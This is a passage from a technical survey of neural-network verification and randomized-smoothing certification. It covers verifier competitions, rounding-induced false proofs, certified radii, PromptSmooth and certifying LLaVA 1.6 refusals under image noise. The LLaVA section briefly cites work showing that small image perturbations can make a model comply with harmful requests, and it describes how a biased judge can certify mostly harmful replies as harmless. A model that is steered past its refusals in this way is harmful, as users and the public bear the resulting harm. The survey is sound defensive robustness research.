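Finding a counterexample counts as solving a query, so a tool can solve most queries while proving few or no properties. On a traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 queries, all by finding counterexamples. The benchmark with the most input values, 1.2 million, contained six queries, and both tools that scored on it found counterexamples for all six.

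The 2025 competition also included a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. This version replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and uses images reduced to 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 queries. But the property requires only that at least one predicted box still contains the right kind of object with sufficient confidence. A detector could satisfy it while missing one of two pedestrians, so the property is much weaker than requiring an accurate box for every visible pedestrian.

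The organisers presented the 2026 results on 24 July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools from 11 teams, with 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, came ninth. Ranks partly reflect how many benchmarks each tool entered, because the final score is the sum of the benchmark scores and some tools entered only about half of the benchmarks.

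The 2026 competition used the same VGG16 and vision transformer benchmarks as before. Its extended track also had a multimodal benchmark, with one network and 50 queries whose time limits averaged about 100 seconds. The queries use only version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which can describe networks with several inputs.

These networks are still much smaller than the vision-language models in use. The smaller of the two Qwen3-VL models in the VLTest experiments has 8 billion parameters, about 105,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Even the action module of the robot model π0.5, with 300 million parameters, is about 4,000 times as large. This comparison is rough, as VGG16 shows, but vision-language models also have many more attention layers and generate their answers token by token. The competition results give no evidence that current tools could prove a useful property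 of such a model from its input pixels to its answer.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make verification easier by including it in training. In certified training, the training objective includes the worst result that the bounds allow for small changes to each image, as well as the result on the image itself. This leads to networks with narrower bounds, usually at the cost of some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark built from such networks, with these results on 10,000 test images per network:

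| Dataset and largest change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The networks trained for larger changes are much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, increasing the allowed change from 2/255 to 8/255 reduces the standard network's accuracy by 26 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore report ordinary accuracy next to certified accuracy, since raising one can lower the other.

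The first two rows also show that unsettled cases can leave the ranking of two networks uncertain. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, 60.3% compared with 66.0%, but it may be the more robust of the two. If all the unsettled images were robust, its share of correct and robust answers would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Only more verification time or better bounds can determine which network is better.

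Certified training changes the weights, so the proof applies only to the retrained model. Certified training therefore cannot help an evaluator assess a vendor's existing model.

### Proofs about one component

When a whole model is too large to verify, an evaluator can verify a small part of it. The toy example is a proof of this kind, because it assumes the features lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. It does not establish which images and questions produce features in those ranges.

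The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP applies the same approach to real text. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical questions. Its designers proceeded as follows:

1. They generated variants of each sentence by changing characters or words, or by asking a language model to rephrase the sentence.
2. They used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to convert the variants into vectors, and worked with 30 numbers per sentence.
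3. They drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of one sentence.
4. They asked verifiers to prove that a small classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries within the 20-second limit for each, proving 433 and refuting 647. But these results cover only the classifier, and Sentence-BERT could place a new paraphrase outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence, so the 647 refutations do not necessarily mean that the classifier mislabels any real rewording.

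To turn a component proof into a proof about the whole model, the evaluator must also show that every allowed input produces features inside the box. For an image or text encoder, this requires the same transformer verification that the component approach was meant to avoid. Testing many inputs can support the assumption that features stay inside the box, but the whole-model claim then rests partly on a statistical or informal argument. Mangal and colleagues' proofs about internal features have the same limitation.

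### Rounding errors and false proofs

The toy example shows how rounding can produce an unjustified proof when a verifier assumes exact arithmetic. The linear bound at x = t = 0.4 is exactly zero. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 1.25 × 0.4 gives 0, but 0.75 × 0.4 − 1.25 × 0.4 + 0.20 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A verifier that only checks whether the bound is above zero would report a proof in the second case. The score is in fact positive here, but the same error could make a verifier report a proof of a property that is false by a tiny amount.

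Rounding also affects the network itself. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice. They first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on their own machine, and then allowed a tolerance of one in a million. In the regular track, the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples was:

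| Tool | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for most of these, and its developer states that its "proved" answers are unsound because they rely on sampling. The other tools' results are more worrying. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 queries received both answers. NNV came first on this benchmark with no tolerance, but with the small tolerance the organisers counted 19 of its proofs as wrong, and its score fell to zero. Rounding may not be the only cause, because NNV also has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

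SoundnessBench tests directly for false proofs. In 2025, each of its 50 queries contained a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. With no tolerance, these answers earned points because no tool had produced a counterexample that met the stricter rule. The benchmark comes from the α,β-CROWN team, whose own tool found all 50 counterexamples, so similar tests from other designers would be useful.

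Relaxing a property by a tolerance can turn a true statement into a false one. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. This makes the scoring fairer, but it does not show what the network will do on other hardware.

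Verifiers can keep rounding errors in their own calculations from invalidating their bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs, but not on the GPUs that the leading tools use for speed. Even a sound proof doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network if it assumes the network computes with exact numbers. An evaluator can allow for this by requiring the proved margin to exceed a bound on the network's rounding error, rather than just zero.

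A reported proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a long-term goal for the competition is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until they do, an evaluator can rerun important queries with a second verifier that uses a different method, and test both verifiers on networks with known counterexamples.

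## Certifying one image by voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing only requires running the model, whereas interval and linear bounds need its weights and lose precision as the network grows. It turns a base model into a smoothed model, which answers by majority vote over many copies of the input with random noise added, and it certifies the outcome of the vote. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to certify a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in this way. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then worked out the largest radius around the input within which a given vote guarantees the same answer.

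### From votes to a radius

Let f be the base model and x the image. The smoothed model g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where the noise ε adds an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Choose σ, for example 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1.
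2. Run f on a few noisy copies of x (they use 100) and note the most common label.
3. Run f on n new noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count how many get this label.
4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound p on the label's true share of the votes, with error probability α.
5. If p is above one half, report the label and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

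Steps 2 and 3 use separate copies because the winning label's share of the copies used to pick it tends to be higher than its true share. With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or reports a label that g gives to every image within R of x.

The formula treats all other labels as one rival with a share of 1 − p. If p_B is an upper bound on the share of the strongest single rival, the full formula is

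R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the winner gets 60% of the votes and four others get 10% each, the simple formula gives 0.25σ and the full one gives 0.77σ. The difference is small when the winner gets nearly all the votes.

### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

Changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f receives much the same images and the vote cannot change much. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues consider the worst base model that would still produce the observed vote.

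Take two labels, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and let A be the set of images that f labels "pedestrian". The cloud around x has probability at least p of landing in A. Someone free to design f would choose A so that the cloud around x + δ lands in it as rarely as possible. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests, gives the best choice: fill A with the images that are least likely in the second cloud relative to the first. At an image z, the ratio of the two probability densities is

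exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst A is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have probability p in the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so its probability of landing in A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

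This is above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.5 leaves "pedestrian" with at least 61% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

The proof uses only f's vote shares, so it holds for a network of any size, even one whose output is partly random. For the same reason, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one for a particular network. The two are equal for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

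### The price of a larger radius

The best possible result is that every copy gets the same label, in which case p = α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the radii are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before, and reaching 2.0 takes about 218,000 copies. Even a model that gives every image the same label, and so has an unlimited true radius, would get only these values. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image for 100,000 copies with ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier.

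### What a radius of 1.60 covers

A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. A change of length 1.60 spread evenly over them moves each value by 1.60/√338,688 = 0.0027, or 0.7 of a grey level on the scale from 0 to 255. Brightening the whole picture by one grey level gives a distance of 2.28, and turning one black pixel white gives √3 = 1.73, so both changes fall outside the radius. An attacker who alters only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels can change each value there by about 12 grey levels and stay within the radius.

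A certificate of this size therefore covers faint, deliberate tampering, but almost no change of weather, lighting or camera position. It does not cover ordinary sensor noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, which also moves the image by about 2.28. The smoothed model would still almost certainly tolerate that noise, because it already adds noise about 127 times as strong. Beyond the certified radius, the most damaging change might succeed, but random changes of the same length are usually much less harmful.

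For small objects, the certified radius can be too large to be meaningful. Painting out the distant pedestrian described earlier changes the image by a distance of 0.44, well inside a radius of 1.60. If a smoothed model is right about two images with different correct answers, their certified radii cannot both exceed half the distance between the images, which is 0.22 here.

### Noise level, accuracy and abstention

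More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a 336-by-336 image has a length of about 291, some 180 times the radius of 1.60. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on noisy images. These are some of their ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
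|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

They also list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. That noise level cannot be right, because voting over 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91. The result is probably for σ = 1.0.

Each noise level limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95, however good the base model is. An evaluator should therefore choose σ based on the radius the application needs, and report ordinary accuracy at that σ.

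High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the noise by four, so σ = 0.5 in the large image does about as much damage as σ = 0.125 in the small one. Higher resolution helps much less with objects that cover only a few pixels. At σ = 0.5, even an ideal detector given the exact location to check would correctly determine whether the distant pedestrian is present in only 67% of the noisy copies.

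When the smoothed model only has to return a label, it needs fewer noisy copies than certifying that label would take. Cohen and colleagues let the model abstain when the top label's lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

An attacker can make the system abstain without leaving the certified radius. Suppose "pedestrian" has 90% of the votes and σ = 0.5, so the radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.6 could reduce that share to 53%, and with 1,000 copies a lead of about 533 to 467 is too small to pass the test. The certificate still holds because the true majority has not changed, but the system has no answer to act on. A car would need a safe response to abstention, such as slowing down.

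The evaluator can also certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps at least 60% of the votes:

R₆₀ = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)).

For 10,000 copies that all agree at σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 1.60 to 1.47. A vote over 1,000 copies would then almost never end in abstention.

### Cleaning the copies with a denoiser

Most vision-language models have had little training on heavily noisy pictures, and retraining them is expensive. Denoised smoothing puts a separate network, the denoiser, in front of the unchanged model. Each copy first receives its noise, then passes through the denoiser and finally reaches the model:

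f(z) = model(denoise(z)).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so the evaluator can treat the denoiser and the model together as the base model and keep the same formula for the radius. The certificate applies only to this combination, so an evaluator who replaces the denoiser must certify every image again. Denoised smoothing trains a denoiser for each noise level, whereas diffusion smoothing uses an existing diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

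*Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate text. It trains a small denoiser placed before the image encoder and a second small network that adjusts the encoder's output, which avoids fine-tuning the language model. A denoiser can make a noisy image look more like the training data, but it cannot recover details that the noise has erased, so the 67% limit for the distant pedestrian would apply to any denoiser.

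### New captions for the same picture

Suppose CLIP matches 99% of the noisy copies of a street scene to "a photo of a pedestrian" rather than "a photo of an empty road". If the user adds "a photo of a cyclist", many of those copies may switch to it, so the old vote count and radius no longer apply. Small changes in wording also affect the vote. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* compared pairs of ImageNet prompts, which are caption templates applied to all 1,000 class names. The winning label's share of votes for the same image often differed widely between two prompts, even when their embeddings had a similarity above 0.98.

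The paper's method, Open Vocabulary Certification, reduces the cost of each new prompt. Its main version uses the fact that CLIP encodes images and captions separately:

1. For the first prompt, encode 100,000 noisy copies of the image and store their embeddings.
2. For a new prompt, encode only the captions.
3. Compare the new caption embeddings with the stored image embeddings, count the winning labels and compute the radius as usual.

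With CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, caching reduced the time per image for a new prompt from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, which is about 46 times faster. With larger encoders, the speed-up reached about 1,000 times. The radii are identical to those from ordinary smoothing, so caching does not reduce accuracy. It requires 205 megabytes of storage per image and noise level, or about 100 gigabytes for 500 images at one noise level.

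A version about 137 times as fast as ordinary smoothing stores only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, which takes 8.4 megabytes, and draws new embeddings from a normal distribution with those values. But the embeddings are not exactly normally distributed, and the resulting radius was sometimes too large. Multiplying p by 0.99 prevented this in the tests shown, but it also lowered the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 2.33σ. No proof supports the 1% correction, so the results are estimates rather than certificates.

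The paper also tests reusing the certificates of earlier prompts. For each image, the method searched for an earlier prompt that gave almost the same labels on 10,000 of the noisy copies, and lowered p by an upper bound on the disagreement. At σ = 0.25, about 30% of the images had a close enough match, and the average speed-up with the ResNet-50 encoder was only 1.32 times. At σ = 1.0, the search made certification slightly slower.

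A user who tries 80 prompts on the same cached copies and keeps the one with the largest radius should divide α by 80, as with any set of candidates certified on the same data. If all 100,000 copies agree, this lowers the radius by only about 3%.

Neither version makes CLIP itself more accurate on noisy images, and its certified accuracy falls considerably as σ increases. The radii also refer to the picture after CLIP's preprocessing. Enlarging a picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the length of a typical change by about seven, so a radius of 0.5 in the enlarged picture corresponds to about 0.07 in the original. CLIP also rescales the colour values, which shrinks the original radius further. Certificates for different models are comparable only if their radii refer to the same image size and colour scale.

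### Learned prompts for medical images

Instead of cleaning the images, an evaluator can adapt the captions to noisy ones. Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, in *PromptSmooth*, do this for CLIP-type models trained on medical pictures. They leave both encoders unchanged and replace the words around each class name with learned vectors. They learn these vectors in two ways:

- The few-shot variant uses 16 labelled images per class, adds noise to them and trains the vectors to give the correct labels.
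- The zero-shot variant uses 100 noisy copies of the test image itself. It adjusts the vectors by one step so that the average prediction over the copies becomes more confident, without using the correct label.

The full method applies the second variant on top of the first. Hussein and colleagues tested it on KatherColon, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with a model called PLIP. They used 500 test images, 10,000 noisy copies of each and α = 0.001, and chose the best of four noise levels for each radius. The certified accuracies in per cent were:

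| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP with ordinary captions | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 39.2 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion smoothing | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Zero-shot PromptSmooth | 49.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
| Few-shot PromptSmooth | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Full PromptSmooth | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

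PLIP's certified accuracy at the larger radii is 11.0%. A model that gave every image the same answer would also score about 11% if the nine classes are about equally common, so reports of certified accuracy need to include this baseline.

The zero-shot and full results have a more serious problem. The proof assumes that one fixed base model labels the copies around both x and x + δ. Zero-shot tuning learns its vectors from the image it receives, so it would learn different vectors from an attacked image x + δ and produce a different base model. The certificate covers the model tuned on the clean image, but a deployed system that receives x + δ never receives that image. The published procedure therefore does not establish the 81.0% for the system as a whole. Treating the tuning as part of f and repeating it for each noisy copy would restore the guarantee but require much more computation.

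The few-shot results do not have this problem, because training fixes the vectors before any test image arrives. They are still well above the denoising methods' results at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and about level with diffusion smoothing at 1.0. On chest X-rays, however, the few-shot variant's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 48.8% on a two-class COVID test and 31.2% on a three-class pneumonia test, which is no better than always giving the same answer would score if the classes were balanced.

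Learned prompts are much faster than the alternatives. In Hussein and colleagues' timings, PromptSmooth took 40 seconds to train and 1.9 seconds to certify an image. Training a denoiser took 8 hours and 47 minutes, and certification then took 17 seconds per image. Diffusion smoothing needed no training but took 4 minutes and 40 seconds per image.

Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) present a successor, PromptSmooth++, in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They argue that text prompts alone leave the image encoder unadapted and work poorly at high noise levels, so PromptSmooth++ adapts the image side too. Its few-shot variant learns vectors for both the text and the image. Its zero-shot variant adds small trainable matrices to the image encoder and tunes them on noisy copies of the test image, again by making the predictions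 more confident. The paper reports significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods across several models and types of medical image. The zero-shot variant raises the same question about the fixed base model. Adapting the image encoder also invalidates cached image embeddings, which text prompts fixed in advance leave intact.

### How many copies are enough

For a model that takes a second or more to write an answer, 100,000 copies per image are out of the question. Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for how much of the average radius a smaller sample retains:

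R_n / R_∞ ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n.

Here R_n is the average radius with n copies, R_∞ is the average radius with unlimited copies, and z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule predicts 46% of R_∞ with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. In an experiment with the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave, as predicted.

The derivation starts from the average effect of sampling, which lowers the bound on the vote share from its true value p to about p − z√(p(1 − p)/n). Converting both to radii gives a relative loss of about c(p) · z/√n, with

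c(p) = √(p(1 − p)) / (φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) · Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the normal density. Seferis and colleagues use an approximation to Φ⁻¹ and treat c(p) as constant at 1.64. They assume that almost all images have a vote share above 0.7, that no share is exactly 0 or 1, and that n is large enough for the normal approximation to the vote count.

In fact, c(p) varies a good deal over that range:

| True vote share p | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
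|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(p) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The rule is reasonably accurate on average for vote shares between about 0.8 and 0.99. It is too optimistic for nearly unanimous votes, which produce the largest radii. If every copy agrees, 1,000 copies give 77% of the radius that 10,000 copies give, while the rule predicts 88%. It also fails for very small samples, since at α = 0.001 it gives a negative radius for fewer than 30 copies. An evaluator can use the rule to plan a test, but the certificate must come from the Clopper-Pearson bound.

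A second rule, under the same assumptions, is that using n copies instead of unlimited ones lowers certified accuracy by at most about z/√n, averaged over radii that correspond to vote shares spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This bound is 33 percentage points for 100 copies and 10 for 1,000. The loss at a single radius can be larger, because many images may have vote shares just above the level that radius requires.

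Seferis and colleagues also use the same copies to pick the winning label and count its votes, instead of drawing a separate first batch to pick the label. With two labels, this at most doubles the probability of a false certificate, so halving α corrects for it.

Often the application needs only a stated radius, not the largest possible. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least Φ(1) = 84.1%, and 40 copies that all agree are enough to certify it at α = 0.001. If a few copies might disagree, the evaluator can use a larger sample but must fix its size before counting the votes.

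## Certifying free text, actions and internal features

Voting over noisy copies of an input certifies a label, but vision-language models return sentences, detectors return boxes and robot models return movements. An evaluator can sort these outputs into a few classes and count votes as before, or bound how much the numbers in an output can change. The meaning of the certificate depends on the classes or distances the evaluator chooses.

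### Why whole sentences make poor labels

Suppose a model answers the same question about 1,000 noisy copies of a street scene (σ = 0.5), and every reply correctly reports a pedestrian, but the two most common wordings get only 20% and 15% of the votes. If each distinct sentence is its own class, no class has a majority and the usual procedure abstains. Even a formula that compares the top two classes gives a radius of only about 0.05, before allowing for sampling error. If all the wordings count as one class, the vote is unanimous and the radius is 1.23.

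Longer replies make the problem worse. If each of 100 tokens independently has a 97% chance of matching the most common wording, only about 5% of replies match it completely.

### Harm labels and robot commands

Seferis and colleagues describe three ways to sort replies into classes. The simplest uses a judge that labels each reply harmful or harmless. The evaluator keeps the question fixed, adds noise to the image and counts the labels.

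The smoothed system then returns a label instead of text, as Seferis and colleagues acknowledge. To answer a user, it must pick one of the replies, and the certificate does not cover each reply separately. If 10% of the replies are harmful, a change close to the certified radius could raise that share to almost half. The system could return a reply only if the judge accepts it, but its safety would then depend on the judge being right about that reply.

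For robots that accept a short list of commands, each command is a class, but these classes can still be too detailed to certify. Suppose 45% of the noisy copies produce base-turn-left-slow, 45% produce base-turn-left-fast and 10% produce base-stop. No command has a majority, although 90% of the votes are for turning left. Merging the two left-turn commands into one class gives a radius of about 0.64 at σ = 0.5, but the certificate no longer guarantees how fast the robot turns.

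### Grouping replies by meaning

Their third method works for any question. It builds the classes from the replies:

1. Generate one reply for each noisy copy.
2. Store the first reply as the representative of the first group, with a count of 1.
3. For each later reply, ask the judge whether it means the same as a stored representative. If it does, add 1 to that group's count. If not, start a new group.
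4. Return the representative of the largest group, with its count.

The count then gives a lower bound on the group's share of the votes, and hence a radius.

The groups can depend on the order of the replies. Suppose a model is asked how many people are crossing and replies "about 10", "about 12" or "about 14" on different copies. A judge might treat neighbouring numbers as equivalent, but not 10 and 14. All three replies then join one group if "about 12" comes first, but "about 14" starts a second group if "about 10" comes first. To avoid this, an evaluator can choose the representative reply from a first batch of copies, as in ordinary smoothing, then ask the judge only whether each reply in a second batch means the same as the representative.

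The resulting certificate establishes that, for every image within the radius, most replies to noisy copies would mean the same as the representative, though their wording may differ. If the judge compares only the answers to the question, it may group "Yes, there is a pedestrian" with "Yes, there is a pedestrian, but you can keep driving".

Like an invariance test, the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. With heavy noise, the winning reply may be that the picture is too unclear to tell. To report certified accuracy, the evaluator must also compare the representative reply with a correct answer.

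### The test on LLaVA 1.6

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless method on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, with the language model Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) as the judge. They used 40 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues (2024), who had shown that small changes to the picture accompanying a request can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The certificate guarantees that no such change within its radius can alter the smoothed label.

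At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, using 100 noisy copies instead of 1,000 cut the average radius by about 40% and certified accuracy by around 10%. The radius shrinks by nearly the same proportion when the votes are unanimous. For one request, the model complied on most of the noisy copies, so there was no "harmless" majority to certify. Testing a handful of copies first is enough to detect such a case and avoid the full run.

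On four A100 graphics processors, certification took 1.6 seconds with up to about 50 copies, because the processors can generate the replies in parallel. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. Seferis and colleagues caution that a production system may already fill its batches with other users' requests.

The reported radii are similar to those of image classifiers, but refusing a request is unusually tolerant of image noise. The picture can be unrelated to the request, so the model does not need to recognise anything in it to refuse. A question about a distant pedestrian would be much harder to answer from images with the same amount of noise.

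### When the judge makes mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless replies and q the share that the judge calls harmless. If the judge misclassifies every reply with the same probability ε, whether the reply is harmful or not, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Seferis and colleagues put the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on q into this formula to get a lower bound on p. The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. These are the values for q = 0.95 and σ = 0.5:

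| What the evaluator knows about the judge | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| It misclassifies exactly 5% of each kind of reply | 1.00 | unlimited |
| It accepts 5% of harmful replies and never rejects a harmless one | 0.947 | 0.81 |
| It is wrong about at most 5% of all replies | 0.90 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the formula counts every "harmful" verdict as a mistake by the judge, so all the replies count as harmless. If the true error rate is 4% instead of 5%, p falls to 0.989 and the radius to 1.15. In the last row, all the errors could be harmful replies that the judge accepted, so only 90% of the replies are certain to be harmless.

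The formula also gives a larger radius when the judge is less accurate. At q = 0.95, the radius is 0.82 for a judge error rate of ε = 0, 0.93 for ε = 0.02 and unlimited for ε = 0.05. An evaluator who knows only that the error rate is at most 5% therefore cannot use 5% as a conservative estimate.

Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe lower bound on p whenever the error rate is below one half, because the formula gives its lowest value at ε = 0. The conclusion holds if the errors are symmetric, but not in general. Suppose 45 of every 100 replies are harmless and the judge accepts all of them, along with 45 of the 55 harmful ones. Its error rate is 45%, but q is 0.90, and the procedure certifies "harmless" with a radius of 0.64 although most of the replies are harmful.

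A safer rule uses only the dangerous kind of error. If the judge accepts a harmful reply with probability at most b, then

p ≥ (q − b)/(1 − b),

however often it rejects harmless replies. The limit b must hold for the replies to this particular picture and request. A judge that accepts 5% of harmful replies on average may accept almost all of those in a certain style. Gemma 2 also saw only the reply and not the request, which can make short or indirect replies hard to classify.

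However, the judge does not have to be accurate on replies to attacked images. The smoothing proof applies to the true classification of the replies as well as to the judge's, so a valid bound on p at the original image guarantees that the true majority class stays the same throughout the radius. In a small test, people can replace the judge. If they read the replies to 100 noisy copies and find them all harmless, the radius is 0.75.

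### Certifying the image encoder's features

Smoothing can also apply to the image encoder alone. *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* averages the encoder's feature vectors over noisy copies of an image and gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averages for the clean and attacked images. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

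Let m be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let u = (1 + m)/2. For any change of length d, the similarity between the averaged features of the changed image and the original features is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − d/σ) − 1.

With m = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the bound is 0.75 for a change of length 0.25 and 0.48 for a change of length 0.5. Because u lies between 0 and 1, like a vote share, the argument about overlapping clouds of noisy images limits how fast u can fall. One step of the proof divides by the length of the averaged vector, which is at most 1. This can only raise a positive similarity, but it lowers a negative one, so the proof does not support the negative bounds that the paper also lists.

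The paper's "booster", which consists of the denoiser and feature-adjusting network described earlier, is trained to bring the features of noisy copies closer to those of the clean image. On 500 ImageNet pictures with a CLIP encoder and σ = 0.5, the booster raised the average bound for a change of length 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.70. The average radius within which the similarity stays at least 0.5 rose from 0.33 to 0.69. These values come from estimates of u with 10,000 copies per image, so a certificate with a stated confidence would need a lower confidence bound on u.

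A similarity of 0.5 is a weak requirement, because it allows the features to turn by 60 degrees. The paper assigns labels by giving each class a reference direction and choosing the class whose direction is closest to the features. If the correct direction is 30 degrees away and the nearest rival is 80 degrees away, the label is guaranteed only if the features turn by less than 25 degrees, which requires a similarity above 0.91.

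With ten ImageNet classes and σ = 0.5, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 83.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 77.0% for ordinary smoothing. At radius 1.5 the figures are 54.0% and 49.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the feature radii. If the features can turn by 60 degrees, a label is safe only if its direction is more than 120 degrees from all the others, and at most one of ten classes can meet that condition. Nearly every certified label therefore needs a similarity above 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the reported accuracies imply an average radius for that similarity of at least 0.9, rather than 0.69. The two tests may have used different features, and an evaluator should find out whether they did before relying on either result.

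### Why stable features do not guarantee stable text

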